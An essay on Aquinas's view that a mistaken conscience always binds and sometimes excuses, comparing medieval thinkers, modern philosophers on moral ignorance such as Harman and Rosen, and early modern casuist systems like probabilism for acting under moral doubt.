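# Aquinas on the erring conscience and the modern debate about moral uncertainty

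## The man who thinks he must fornicate, and why a mistaken conscience binds

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar who became a standard authority in Catholic moral theology, asked whether a mistaken conscience *binds*, meaning that a person does wrong by acting against it, and whether it *excuses*, meaning that a person who acts on it is free of blame. He answered that it always binds and sometimes excuses. Between the 16th and 18th centuries, the casuists (theologians who settled particular cases of conscience) argued at length over what to do when conscience is unsure. Philosophers have since returned to these questions under the names of moral ignorance (knowing the relevant facts but not that an act is wrong) and moral uncertainty (being unsure which moral claims are true).

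In *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6, written around 1271, Aquinas considers a man who mistakenly concludes that he ought to fornicate, that is, to have sex outside marriage, but abstains. Aquinas thinks that abstaining is good, so the man has done what the moral law requires, yet Aquinas still holds that he has sinned.

### How a conscience comes to be mistaken

Conscience, for Aquinas, is neither a feeling nor an inner voice. In *Question Seventeen* of *De veritate*, a set of disputations from his first years as a master at Paris (1256–1259), he argues that the word names an act, the act of applying what one knows to a particular deed. That knowledge begins with synderesis, an inborn and, he thinks, infallible grasp of the most general moral principles. But synderesis is general and deeds are particular, so a further judgement has to connect the two, and Aquinas models the connection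 on a syllogism:

- Synderesis: I must do nothing that God's law forbids.
- A further judgement: God's law forbids intercourse with this woman.
- Conscience: I must abstain from this intercourse.

The first premise cannot be false, but the second can, as with the heretics Aquinas mentions who believe that God has forbidden all oaths. A person may also reason badly from true premises. Only a few conclusions cannot be wrong, because they merely restate the principle. For example, Aquinas thinks nobody can conclude in conscience that some evil should be done. The model predates Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* gives an example from Philip the Chancellor, who wrote the first treatise on conscience in the early 13th century. Philip combined the principle that those who falsely claim to be the Son of God deserve death with the false premise that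 Christ was one of them.

Aquinas does not spell out the reasoning of the man who thinks he must fornicate, but it is easy to supply: I must do what God commands; God commands me to fornicate; so I must fornicate. Perhaps a false prophet has persuaded him of the second premise. The case is hard because the first premise is true and the man sincerely holds it. He still cares about God's law but is mistaken about what it commands.

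Aquinas explains in *Question Seventeen* what it means for such a conclusion to bind him. He starts from the literal sense, in which a man tied with a rope has to stay where he is. Nothing can force the will in that way, so the necessity that binds it must be conditional: one has to do something *if* one is to gain some good or avoid some evil. A king's command binds a subject in this way only once he knows of it, much as a physical force acts only on what it touches. Conscience applies God's law to a particular deed, so it binds by the power of that law and has no authority of its own.

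Aquinas also holds that if conscience binds me to do something, I sin by not doing it, but I do not necessarily act well by doing it. He compares the "counsels", recommendations that go beyond what the commandments require. Following a counsel is good, but counsels do not bind, because ignoring one is no sin. Readers have often missed this distinction between binding and goodness. Some theologians, beginning with Karl Rahner in the 20th century, have cited Aquinas in support of the idea that acts done from an erring conscience can be morally good. Aaron Pidel's *Aquinas on the Limited Authority of Erroneous Conscience* (2025) opposes this reading. Pidel's view fits the definition in *De veritate* better, since the fact that a conscience binds does not determine whether obeying it is good. Whether obeying it is at least blameless depends on how the person came to be mistaken.

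### The argument of article 5

Aquinas first sets out a view that he rejects. Its holders sort acts into those that are good of their kind, those that are bad of their kind, and those that are indifferent, such as picking up a leaf from the ground. They hold that if a man wrongly believes he must not pick up leaves, his belief binds him, and he sins if he picks one up. But if he wrongly believes that he must do something bad of its kind, or must not do something good and necessary for salvation, his belief does not bind him. On this view, a man who thinks he must fornicate does not sin by abstaining.

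Aquinas does not name these opponents. Alexander of Hales, the first Franciscan to hold a chair of theology at Paris, had taught a similar view, according to *With a Pure Conscience*, Levy's (2025) history of medieval ideas about conscience and liberty. Alexander held that a person whose conscience prescribes something essentially evil is not obliged to follow it. The person must set it aside, and sins by obeying it. This view is attractive because it prevents a person's error from turning an evil act into a duty.

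Aquinas thinks the trouble with his opponents' view lies in what they concede about the leaf. Picking up a leaf is not bad in itself, so if a man sins by doing it against his conscience, it can only be bad because he judged it bad. And if a judgement can make it bad to will an indifferent act, there seems to be no reason why it can't also make it bad to will a good one.

1. An act of willing takes its goodness or badness from its object.
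2. The object of the will is whatever reason proposes to it, as reason proposes it.
3. So when a person's reason proposes something as bad and he wills it, he wills it under the aspect of something bad.
4. So his willing is bad, whatever the thing is like in itself.

Aquinas accepts the consequences, which is a large concession for a 13th-century theologian. Abstaining from fornication is good, but someone who abstains while believing that abstaining is bad has a bad will. The same is true of someone who chooses to believe in Christ while judging it bad to do so, even though that belief is good in itself and necessary for salvation.

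The badness in these cases is *per accidens*, meaning that it belongs to the object only because of how the person apprehends it. *Question Seventeen* illustrates this with a man who loves wine for its sweetness. He loves sweetness for itself and the wine only incidentally. In the same way, a man with a false conscience clings to it because he thinks it is correct. Strictly speaking, he is attached to correctness, and only incidentally to the false conscience.

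The argument depends mostly on step 3, which there is reason to doubt. Aquinas held elsewhere that people always will things as good in some respect. The man who abstains presumably wants something by it, such as a quiet evening or his good name, and he does not abstain *because* abstaining is wrong. "He judged it bad and willed it" is therefore not quite the same as "he willed it as bad". The argument needs the further premise that anyone who goes ahead with what he takes to be wrong thereby places too little value on acting rightly, whatever else he wants.

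Aquinas makes a similar point in his answer to an objection about rank. Augustine had said that nobody need obey a proconsul, a Roman provincial governor, who commands what the emperor forbids. The objection is that God outranks human reason as the emperor outranks the proconsul, so nobody need obey a mistaken reason that contradicts God's law. Aquinas replies that this holds only for someone who *knows* that the two commands conflict. If a man believes that the proconsul's order is the emperor's own, he scorns the emperor by scorning it. The earlier version in *Question Seventeen* is stronger. There Aquinas imagines that the emperor's orders can reach a man only through the proconsul, who merely recites them. Despising the proconsul's order then amounts to despising the emperor's, whether the proconsul is telling the truth or lying. Aquinas thinks our access to God's law is like that, because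 we can reach God's commands only through our own judgement of what they are.

This is also the best answer to the puzzle of how conscience can bind a man to fornicate if it binds only by the power of God's law and God has issued no such command. The man's sincerity can't explain it, because for Aquinas sincerity cannot make law. *Aquinas on Wrong Judgments of Conscience* (Wu 2022) reconstructs the obligation as a union of the integrity of the conscientious agent and the sovereignty of divine law. That seems right as a reading of the proconsul passages. The person owes allegiance to the law, and he can show or refuse it only by acting on, or against, what he believes the law to be. This reading also shows how much the argument depends on theology. Someone who believes in moral truths without a lawgiver will find it harder to say whom the man slights by abstaining.

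One objection remains. Every sin belongs to some kind, such as theft, lying or gluttony, but abstaining from fornication seems to belong to none. Aquinas answers that a person who judges something bad always judges it bad in some respect, for instance as disobedient to God or as scandalous. The sin belongs to whatever kind the person had in mind.

### Bonaventure, and laying a conscience aside

Bonaventure (c. 1217–1274), who taught at Paris a few years before Aquinas and later led the Franciscan order, is usually taken to hold the opposite view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for him a conscience that contradicts God's will "does not bind", and that a person is always obliged either to follow his conscience or to correct it. A person must act on his conscience when what it prescribes agrees with God's law or goes beyond that law without conflict, and must get rid of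 it when it contradicts that law.

The contrast looks much smaller in Bonaventure's Latin, which Chalmers (2009) quotes at length in *Conscience in Context*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the idea. Bonaventure writes that acting against conscience is *always* a sin, because it always involves contempt of God. A man who does the opposite of what his conscience dictates, while he still has that conscience, sins by the spirit in which he acts, even if the deed itself pleases God. Aquinas defines a binding conscience as one that a person cannot act against without sinning, so by his definition Bonaventure's erring conscience binds too.

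In *Question Seventeen*, Aquinas argues that a correct conscience binds in every event, while a mistaken one binds only conditionally. Someone whose conscience tells him to avoid adultery sins if he disobeys it and also sins if he discards it. Someone who thinks he must fornicate is bound only as long as he goes on thinking so. He can change his mind without sin, and he ought to. Until he does, he sins if he abstains, and he also sins if he goes ahead, because he should have known the law that forbids it. Aquinas compares him to a man who owes alms but means to give them only for show. That man sins whether he gives or withholds them, but he can drop the intention. Bonaventure likewise says that nobody is perplexed for longer than the error lasts, and he advises asking wiser people or, if there are none, praying.

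Aquinas and Bonaventure agree about nearly everything in the case of the man who thinks he must fornicate. The man does wrong if he abstains against his conscience, he does wrong if he fornicates, and he must give up the belief. The two friars differ in emphasis. Levy calls Aquinas's approach "decidedly different" from that of the Franciscans, which is accurate for Alexander of Hales but overstates the distance from Bonaventure.

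Bonaventure and Aquinas do disagree about superiors. A friar might wrongly believe that God requires something morally indifferent of him, while his superior orders the contrary. For Bonaventure, the superior's command outranks the friar's conscience, especially when the superior is commanding what he can and should. For Aquinas, in *Question Seventeen*, the friar sins either way while his error lasts, but he sins *more* by going against his conscience, because he believes it tells him what God requires, and God is greater than any prelate. Aquinas concedes that the bond of conscience is easier to undo, because the friar's false belief can change but his duty to his superior cannot. Chalmers traces Bonaventure's position partly to the Franciscan vow of obedience. If so, Bonaventure was stricter than Francis himself, whose rule of 1221 released a friar from any command that went against his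 conscience.

The idea of laying a conscience aside was still current in 1521, when Martin Luther told the imperial assembly at Worms that he could not act against his conscience. The archbishop of Trier's official answered, "Depone conscientiam, Martine," telling him to lay his conscience aside because it was in error. Levy stresses that the official was asking Luther to give up that conscience, not to act against it while he still had it. But a person may not be able to do this on command. People seldom drop a belief because someone in authority has called it false, and a person who could see the error for himself would already have stopped believing it.

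### Huckleberry Finn

Few modern readers share Aquinas's view of fornication, so his example can seem odd. Philosophers who discuss the same problem today tend to use Huck from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Having grown up among slaveholders, Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him escape is stealing from a woman who has never done Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth, cannot get the words out, and says "white". Afterwards he feels low, sure that he has done wrong. Much later he writes to Miss Watson to say where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time. Then he starts remembering Jim's kindness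 to him, says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears the letter up.

Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into philosophy in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). According to Bennett, Huck has a bad morality but good sympathies, and he acts on his sympathies. Every argument Huck can produce favours turning Jim in, and he has only feeling to set against them. Bennett concludes that people should let their sympathies correct their principles. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her account, a person deserves praise for a right act when the considerations that move him are the ones that make it right. Over weeks on the raft, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, although he could never state it as a reason. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and Arpaly calls Huck's case *inverse*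 akrasia because his judgement is the worse guide. Brian Weatherson generalises the point in *Normative Externalism* (2019). He argues that the most important standards for judging people do not depend on what those people believe the standards to be, and that a good person cares about Jim more than about doing whatever counts as right.

Article 5 implies that Huck sins. He fits it better than the man who abstains from fornication, whose motive we have to invent. Huck believes that God is against him and that he will burn for what he is doing, so as far as he can tell, he is knowingly defying God. The kind of sin is also clear, since he thinks he is guilty of theft and of ingratitude to Miss Watson. Aquinas also allows for inverse akrasia, citing Aristotle's remark that the incontinent man is, strictly speaking, one who fails to follow correct reason, but *per accidens* also one who fails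 to follow incorrect reason.

A defender of Aquinas cannot excuse Huck by arguing that his sense of Jim as a person is itself a moral judgement, so that his reason is not wholly mistaken. In *Question Seventeen*, Aquinas says that natural reason gives everyone the materials to see through a false conscience, but that until a person actually draws the right conclusion, he is still in error and his conscience still binds. Huck never draws that conclusion, and his sympathy cannot count as a second conscience if Wu is right that for Aquinas judgements of conscience are purely cognitive, not affective.

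The remaining remedy, on which Aquinas and Bonaventure agree, is to give up the false belief, and Huck's case is a serious problem for it. Bonaventure advised consulting the wise or praying. The respectable people Huck might consult are the ones who taught him that helping a slave escape is theft. He does try to pray, but for the strength to give Jim up. In a society that has gone wrong as a whole, the approved ways of correcting a conscience make it worse. Huck's feeling for Jim might have corrected his conscience, but according to article 5, he sins by acting on it.

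Still, the case for praising Huck leaves out what he decides after lying to the two men. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had told the truth, and he resolves to do whichever comes handiest from then on. Huck as Bennett and Arpaly describe him is admirable on the raft with Jim, but if he has given up asking what is right, he may treat someone he has not come to like less well.

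William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the idea that moral beliefs bear on how a person should choose. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they reply that we need not pick one verdict. We can judge agents both by whether their choices cohere with their own moral beliefs and by whether those beliefs are true. A critic who admires Huck and one who finds him at odds with himself may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The reply seems sound, but it does not yet account for the admiration. Huck fails on both measures, since his choice clashes with his beliefs and his beliefs are false. He responds rightly to Jim, but his beliefs leave that response out, and we need Arpaly's account to explain it. Aquinas also considers both what a person wills and what the person takes it to be, but he draws a single verdict from the two. He holds that a will is good only if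 its object is good in fact and the person judges it good. Huck wills something good but does not judge it good, so he gets no credit for it.

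## Killers who think they are doing right, and whether a mistaken conscience excuses

In John's Gospel, Jesus warns his apostles that the people who kill them will believe they are serving God. Aquinas cites these killers in q. 19, a. 6, the companion to the article on the man who thinks he must fornicate. They followed their reason, yet Aquinas assumes that their wills were bad. So although it is always wrong to defy a mistaken conscience, it can also be wrong to obey one. He says this depends on whether the mistake excuses the person who makes it.

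Peter Abelard (1079–1142), the most famous teacher in Paris in his day, had reached a milder verdict. In *On Sin*, a passage from his *Ethics*, he asks whether those who persecuted Christ or the martyrs sinned by doing what they thought would please God. He had defined sin as contempt for God, or consent to something one believes one should not consent to, and he writes that by this definition we cannot say they sinned. He reasons that people who reject Christ because they think the Christian faith offends God are acting for God's sake, and he sees no contempt in this. He thinks nobody can be saved without faith, but he does not count the lack of it as a sin.

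Abelard then raises the objection that Christ prayed "Father, forgive them, for they know not what they do", and there is nothing to forgive where there is no fault. Constant Mews, introducing *On Sin*, presents Abelard's view as the implication of this prayer, but in the Latin Abelard treats the prayer as an objection he has to answer. Later in the *Ethics* he answers that "sin" has looser senses. The persecutors sinned in what they did, but their fault would have been graver if they had spared their victims against their conscience. He also does not call their intention good, because an intention is good only if it really is what the person takes it to be. Around 1141 a church council at Sens still condemned the claim that those who crucified Christ in ignorance had not sinned.

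Abelard looks only at what the persecutors believed when they acted. Aquinas also wants to know how they came to believe it.

### Ignorance that a person has willed

An act is morally good or bad only if it is voluntary, so ignorance excuses when it makes the act involuntary. Aquinas holds that it cannot do this if the person willed the ignorance in any way. He works out the test in q. 6, a. 8, with examples:

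- An archer takes proper care, does not know that someone is coming down the road, and kills him. He would not have shot if he had known, so his ignorance makes the killing involuntary.
- A hunter shoots at what he thinks is a stag and kills his enemy, whom he would gladly have killed anyway. He did not will this killing, but it does not go against his will either.
- A person chooses not to find out whether something is wrong, so as to have an excuse or to go on sinning undisturbed. He wills his ignorance directly.
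- A person does not trouble to learn what he ought to know. He wills his ignorance indirectly, through negligence.

Later theologians called ignorance vincible if the person could and should have removed it, and invincible if due care would not have removed it. Aquinas applies this test to the crucifixion in the third part of the *Summa*. He thinks the leaders who called for Christ's death had seen the signs of who he was and refused to accept them out of hatred and envy, so their ignorance did not excuse them. In his view, ignorance lessened the guilt of the ordinary people, and the Roman soldiers, who did not know the Jewish law, were more excusable still.

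In article 6, Aquinas compares two men. One believes he is obliged to sleep with another man's wife. The other sleeps with a woman he mistakes for his own wife. In the Latin text, she asks him for the marital debt, the sex that spouses owed each other under medieval church law, so both men think they are doing their duty. Aquinas excuses the second man, provided he was not negligent, because he was ignorant of a circumstance. He does not excuse the first, because that man is ignorant of God's law, which he is obliged to know.

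### Excused, or good?

Aquinas holds that conscience can make a good act bad but not a bad act good. This may seem unfair, but he defends it with a maxim from Dionysius, a Christian writer of around 500. An act is good only if everything about it is right, so a single defect, in the deed or in the person's judgement of it, is enough to make it bad.

Taken strictly, this rule would also condemn the man who mistakes another woman for his wife, since he does commit adultery. Aquinas must therefore apply the test of ignorance first, and count a defect in the deed only when the person is responsible for it. Even when ignorance excuses the man, Aquinas says only that his will is "not bad", because involuntary ignorance removes the moral goodness of an act along with its badness.

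This supports Pidel against Rahner's followers, who think such an act can be good, not merely excused. Pidel also objects, in *Aquinas on the Limited Authority of Erroneous Conscience*, that their reading isolates the act of conscience from synderesis and prudence, the habits meant to regulate it.

William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347), an English Franciscan, did take the further step. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beggar asks a passer-by for money. The passer-by knows that one should help those in extreme need, judges with due care that the man is desperate, and gives. The beggar is a rich man in disguise. Ockham holds that the gift is still virtuous, and that it earns merit if made out of love for God, because the giver could not have avoided the error and his will was right even though his intellect was wrong. If the passer-by had refused, Ockham thinks,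 he would have despised his own reason and sinned mortally.

The encyclopedia suggests that Ockham may also have had another reason: if disobeying such a conscience deserves punishment, being excused is too small a reward for obeying it. That argument is weak, because people often earn little credit for doing what they would deserve punishment for omitting, such as paying their debts. Ockham's point about the will is better. The giver wanted to relieve need and took care to find out whether there was any, and it is hard to see how he could have been more charitable. But the example is also easier than the one about the wrong woman, because giving money to a rich man is a waste, whereas Aquinas considers adultery a bad kind of act. And Ockham's giver follows a correct moral principle and is mistaken about the facts, so the example does not help to defend the killers of the apostles.

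The man who believes he has a duty to commit adultery, like the man who thinks he must fornicate, seems to sin whether or not he follows his conscience. Aquinas again replies that he can give up his error, since his ignorance is vincible and voluntary. On this view nobody gets into this position innocently, because a blameless mistake excuses, and a man may act on it without sin. Someone who is to blame for his mistake has an earlier fault to undo.

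The reply is less convincing when someone has little time to correct his error. Suppose that a man has neglected for years to learn what he should, and now believes that he must kill someone tonight. He could wait and ask for advice if he thought the killing was merely permitted, but he thinks it is required, so even waiting would go against his conscience. Aquinas has shown that the man could have avoided this dilemma, which may be enough to justify blaming him, but not that he can escape it in time.

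### Can anyone be blamelessly ignorant of the moral law?

Whether a mistaken conscience excuses depends on what the person is obliged to know. In q. 76, a. 2, Aquinas says that everyone must know the articles of faith, the general precepts of the law, and the duties of their own position. Nobody is normally obliged to know the theorems of geometry. Aquinas calls ignorance invincible when study could not have overcome it, and he says that such ignorance is never a sin.

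He also admits that whole peoples can go wrong. In q. 94, a. 6, he says that nothing can blot out the most general principles of natural law, but "evil persuasions" or "vicious customs and corrupt habits" can blot out the more detailed precepts that follow from them. Two articles earlier he mentions the ancient Germans, who, according to Julius Caesar, saw nothing wrong in robbery. A German boy raised among robbers does not seem to have neglected anything.

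According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas excuses only ignorance of fact and treats ignorance of moral principles as culpable. This fits his examples, but his rule in q. 76 depends on whether study can overcome the ignorance, and it makes no exception for moral questions. In q. 100, a. 1, he distinguishes precepts that everyone's reason grasps at once, such as those against killing and stealing, from precepts that only the wise work out and others must learn from them. His principles therefore imply that a person with no wise teachers could be blamelessly ignorant of a precept of the second kind, although he gives no example. The German robber is ignorant of a precept of the first kind, so these principles don't excuse him unless Aquinas was wrong about what everyone's reason grasps at once.

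In December 1690 the Holy Office, the papal body that judged doctrine, condemned 31 propositions, mostly from the Jansenists, a strict movement that followed Augustine on sin and grace. According to the second proposition, invincible ignorance of natural law exists, but since the Fall it does not excuse anyone who acts on it from formal sin. Formal sin is wrongdoing of which the doer is guilty, as opposed to merely doing something that is in fact wrong. Condemning this proposition implied that such ignorance can excuse. Strictly, one could also reject the proposition by denying that anyone is ever invincibly ignorant of natural law, so the decree does not settle how often the excuse applies. The Holy Office did not side with Abelard either, since in August it had condemned the thesis that a grave wrong is no offence against God if the person does not know God or is not thinking of him.

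### Rosen's argument

Among recent philosophers, Gideon Rosen has pressed the case for excusing moral ignorance furthest. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out his argument before attacking it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if he broke some duty about managing his beliefs, such as a duty to ask questions, take notes or stop and think.
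3. He either knew that he was breaking this duty or broke it from ignorance, and if from ignorance, steps 1 and 2 apply again.
4. So all blame must go back to some act that the person did while knowing he should not.

Rosen gives the example of a surgeon who orders type A blood for a type B patient because she forgot to recheck the chart. It did not occur to her then that she should check, so she is to blame only if she had knowingly failed earlier, for instance by not asking for a reminder when she knew she was forgetful. He also considers an ancient slaveholder. Slaves in that society were captives of war, and everyone knew slavery was miserable, but nobody suggested that keeping slaves was wrong. Rosen concludes that the slaveholder is blameless, because he has thought about morality as much as most people do and has ignored no argument.

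The first two steps are close to Aquinas, who also traces blame for an ignorant act back to the ignorance. Aquinas differs from Rosen at step 3, because he blames people for neglecting to learn what they ought to know even if they did not know they were neglecting it. Rosen's requirement that they knew would excuse nearly everyone, since careless people seldom notice that they are being careless. Michelle Moody-Adams, whom Harman cites against Rosen, revives another part of Aquinas's test under its old name, "affected ignorance". Slaveholders profited from not seeing that slavery was wrong, and people tend to avoid evidence of what they do not want to see.

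Harman thinks these replies do not go far enough, because they still depend on finding some fault in how the person formed his beliefs. William FitzPatrick, for example, argues that a ruthless businessman must have been lazy or arrogant in his thinking, since business ethics is not so hard. Harman answers that it is hard, and that people listen to both sides, think for a long time, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

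### Max and the shopkeeper

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes a hypothetical man, Max, who works for a Mafia family. Max believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's finances require it, and he would be ashamed not to. He has thought about morality as much as most people and has taken the arguments against his view seriously, but he thinks other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (Harman 2019) gives a fuller version of the case, in which the victim is a shopkeeper who will not pay for protection.

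Many people would excuse Max by analogy with mistakes of fact. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is medicine, and it is poison. She is blameless, and the reason seems to be that she did not know she was doing wrong. Max did not know that either. But Harman points out that two principles would explain why Anne is blameless:

- *Weaker principle:* a person is blameworthy only if her act has features that make it wrong and she believes that it has them.
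- *Stronger principle:* a person is blameworthy only if, in addition, she believes that those features make it wrong.

The weaker principle is enough to excuse Anne, because she did not believe that she was poisoning anyone. Max knows that he is killing an innocent man, so only the stronger principle would excuse him, and Anne's case gives us no reason to accept that principle. This removes one argument for excusing Max but does not show that he is to blame. To show that, Harman relies on our reaction to him, which she thinks is clear.

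Harman explains this reaction with a view she develops from Nomy Arpaly's, on which a person is blameworthy for a wrong act when it results from caring too little about what in fact matters morally. Max wants to do the right thing, whatever that may be, but that is not enough, because he cares too little about the shopkeeper's life. Harman adds that his belief is itself blameworthy, because to think the killing right is to give the shopkeeper's life too little weight. She grants that it would be odd to blame Max for the killing but not for the belief. In her view, though, he is to blame for both because both show the same lack of care, and his blame for the killing does not derive from his blame for the belief.

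Harman accepts that Max is unlucky to have grown up where he did. She compares two people who drive home after drinking too much, one of whom kills a child. That driver is blameworthy for a death, even though the other was only luckier. She even holds that sincerity can make things worse. In her example, Kurt campaigns against same-sex marriage because he believes it is wrong, while Louis sees nothing wrong with it but campaigns against it for money. A gay man who cannot marry as a result may resent both, but he has a further grievance against Kurt, who thinks the man's relationship is worth less than other people's.

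The weakness of this account is that "caring enough" is unclear. Suppose Max lies awake over the shopkeeper, begs the family to spare him, and kills him in tears because he believes he must. Max seems to care a good deal. If caring enough means caring so much that one does not kill, the account blames every such killer by definition and no longer explains why he is to blame. If it means something less, Max may care enough to escape blame.

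Abbate (2020), in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*, discusses a puzzle about Harman's later position. Harman holds that moral ignorance is always blameworthy, but that failing to realise a fact sometimes excuses, even when the person had sufficient evidence for it. Harman does not explain the difference. Her account of caring suggests an explanation, since a tired person can overlook a fact about someone she loves, whereas a settled view that someone's life counts for little is harder to attribute to tiredness. But this explanation would not cover a person who misses a moral conclusion merely because the argument for it is difficult.

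### Having done one's best

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree with Harman, though they accept that certainty alone does not excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was sure it was right. They think someone who has taken in all the available moral and factual evidence, and has done her best to find out what makes acts wrong, has done all we can expect of her. It would have been better if she had found the truth, but they do not think her failure makes her less praiseworthy.

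Hitler is an easy example, because nobody supposes that he did his best. Max is harder, because Harman stipulates that he met the ordinary duties of reflection. But meeting those duties may fall short of doing his best. Max has thought about morality a reasonable amount, which might be enough for someone deciding whether to tell a white lie. A man who is about to kill, and who knows that most people would call it murder, has reason to do much more. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord can therefore blame the Max whom Harman describes. They would have trouble with a Max who spent years on the question and reached the same answer, because their reply seems to excuse him.

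Aquinas and Harman can both blame Max, but for different reasons. Aquinas thinks everyone's reason can grasp the precept against killing the innocent, and everyone is obliged to know it. Max's ignorance of it is therefore voluntary, and so is the killing that follows. For Harman, Max is to blame because he knew he was killing an innocent man for money, regardless of how he came to be ignorant of the precept.

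If Max takes pity on the shopkeeper and lets him go, Aquinas has to say that Max sins against his conscience, as he would say of Huck. Harman, by contrast, praises Huck for protecting Jim and blames him only for believing that he ought to turn Jim in. She could judge Max the same way.

Harman and Aquinas also differ if no amount of care would have corrected Max's belief. Harman would still blame him and call him unlucky. Aquinas would have to excuse him, because he held that invincible ignorance is never a sin, unless he denied that such a man could exist. That denial is hard to sustain, because people have deliberately killed the innocent in blood feuds and thought it their duty.

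## The merchant with a disputed contract, and how to act on a doubtful conscience

The man who thinks he must fornicate and the killers of the apostles are mistaken but not in doubt. Someone in doubt has a different problem, because he has not reached a verdict to follow or defy.

In an invented case set around 1600, a trading partner offers a merchant in Seville a contract. The merchant would invest 1,000 ducats in the partner's business for a year, and the partner would guarantee to return the full sum plus 50 ducats, however the business does. Some theologians call this a loan at interest, which the Church condemned as usury. Others call it a lawful partnership with insurance added. The merchant hears both sides and cannot decide who is right.

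It is wrong to act against conscience, but the merchant has not decided whether the contract is sinful, so signing it would not break that rule. He still cannot simply sign, because signing while thinking that it may well be a sin would show that he is willing to sin for 50 ducats. Di Giulio (2024), in *Between Faith and Judgement*, explains that medieval theologians thought it gravely sinful even to put oneself in danger of sinning, and that they relied on an old maxim, *quod dubitas, ne feceris* ("if you doubt, don't do it"). But a merchant who refused every contract that some theologian had questioned would lose much of his trade.

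### What made an opinion probable

Casuists asked whether the view that the contract is lawful was a *probable* opinion. The term comes from the Latin *probare*, to approve, and a probable opinion was one with good enough reasons behind it for a sensible person to adopt it, even if the other side had better ones. It did not have to be more likely true than false, so two contradictory opinions could both be probable.

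Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), a reprint of J. M. Harty's 1911 *Catholic Encyclopedia* article, gives the usual standard, by which an opinion is "solidly probable" if the arguments or authorities for it can win the assent of many prudent people. Most probabilists thought five or six theologians were enough, if they were learned and prudent, had reached the view independently, and had answered every serious argument against it. Official rulings took precedence. One theologian of exceptional standing could also be enough, but writers who merely collected other people's opinions were not, however many there were.

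Suppose the merchant has studied the arguments and consulted the experts he can reach, as all the casuists required, and finds the case against the contract stronger by 60 to 40, or finds the two sides even. The casuists did not use such numbers, which misleadingly imply that whatever strengthens one side must weaken the other. Probabilists denied this where the two opinions rest on different grounds, such as the wording of a papal decree and the nature of partnership. So "40" here stands for a respectable opinion with weaker support than its rival.

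### Whether he may sign

The casuists called the opinion that favours the law the *safe* one, because a person who follows it runs no risk of breaking the law. The opposite opinion favours *liberty*, and the casuists' systems differ over when a person may follow it.

| System | He may follow the opinion for liberty if... | 60 to 40 against | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | it is certain, or in milder versions nearly so | Refuse | Refuse |
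| Probabiliorism | it is the more probable | Refuse | Refuse |
| Equiprobabilism | it is about equally probable, and the doubt is whether a law exists | Refuse | Sign |
| Probabilism | it is solidly probable, even if less so than its rival | Sign | Sign |
| Compensationism | he has reason enough to run the risk | Sign only for a weighty reason | Sign for a lesser reason |

Tutiorists and probabiliorists give the merchant the same advice in both cases. They would disagree only if the arguments were 60 to 40 in the contract's favour, in which case a probabiliorist would let him sign. A sixth group, the laxists, let people follow an opinion that was only slightly probable, so they would let him sign even if little more than one eccentric author supported his doing so.

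Equiprobabilists borrowed from property disputes the rule that the possessor has the better claim when ownership is in doubt. The merchant doubts whether the ban on usury covers his contract, so his liberty is "in possession" and he may sign if the arguments on each side are equally strong. If the king had certainly banned such contracts and the merchant was unsure whether he had since lifted the ban, the law would be in possession and the merchant would have to refuse. Probabilists replied that liberty is always in possession, because there must first be free people for a law to bind.

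Compensationists appeared much later, in the 19th century, and won few followers. The encyclopedia article *Compensationism* explains that they held a doubtful law to be imperfectly known, and so imperfectly binding. A person should normally obey it, but may risk breaking it if he has a reason proportionate to the gravity of the law and the strength of the arguments on each side. They compared this to acts with both a good and a bad effect, which also need a proportionate reason. On this view, the merchant should probably refuse the contract if he only wants to add 50 ducats to a fortune, but he might sign if it would save his household from ruin. Probabilists objected that someone with no such reason would have to refuse whenever he was not certain, which is a return to tutiorism, and that keeping one's liberty is itself a sufficient reason.

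Probabilism had limits too. Catholic Answers lists the validity of the sacraments, the means to salvation and other people's established rights as matters in which a probable opinion is not enough. Someone who had certainly owed a debt but only probably paid it had to pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt. A critic might say that the merchant's contract falls under the exception for established rights, since usury wrongs the borrower. A probabilist could answer that the borrower's right is not established, because the theologians dispute it. That is a fair reading of the rule, but the borrower loses if the merchant has chosen the wrong opinion.

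A person also could not rely on two opposing probable opinions at once. A priest unsure whether Friday had ended could not assume that it had so he could eat meat, and also assume that it had not so he could put off Friday's last prayers. By the same reasoning, the merchant could not call his contract a partnership in the confessional and a loan in court.

### How a doubtful law makes for a certain conscience

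Even probabilists agreed that nobody may act while doubting whether he is allowed to. They separated two questions that the merchant might ask: whether the contract is usury, and whether he may sign it here and now. He can stay unsure about the first and still become certain about the second, by means of a *reflex principle*, a rule about what to do in doubt. The best known is *lex dubia non obligat*, a doubtful law does not bind:

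1. A doubtful law does not bind.
2. Serious theologians hold that the law against usury does not cover this contract, so the law is doubtful here.
3. So I am not bound to refuse the contract.

The conclusion is an act of conscience in Aquinas's sense, so if the merchant signs, he follows his conscience. The German theologian Joseph Mausbach, in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, accordingly objects to the charge that probabilism lets people act against their own convictions. His defence works for the merchant at 60 to 40, who leans towards thinking the contract usurious but is not convinced of it. Probabilists did not extend the permission to a merchant who was morally certain that the contract was usurious, even if some theologians disagreed with him.

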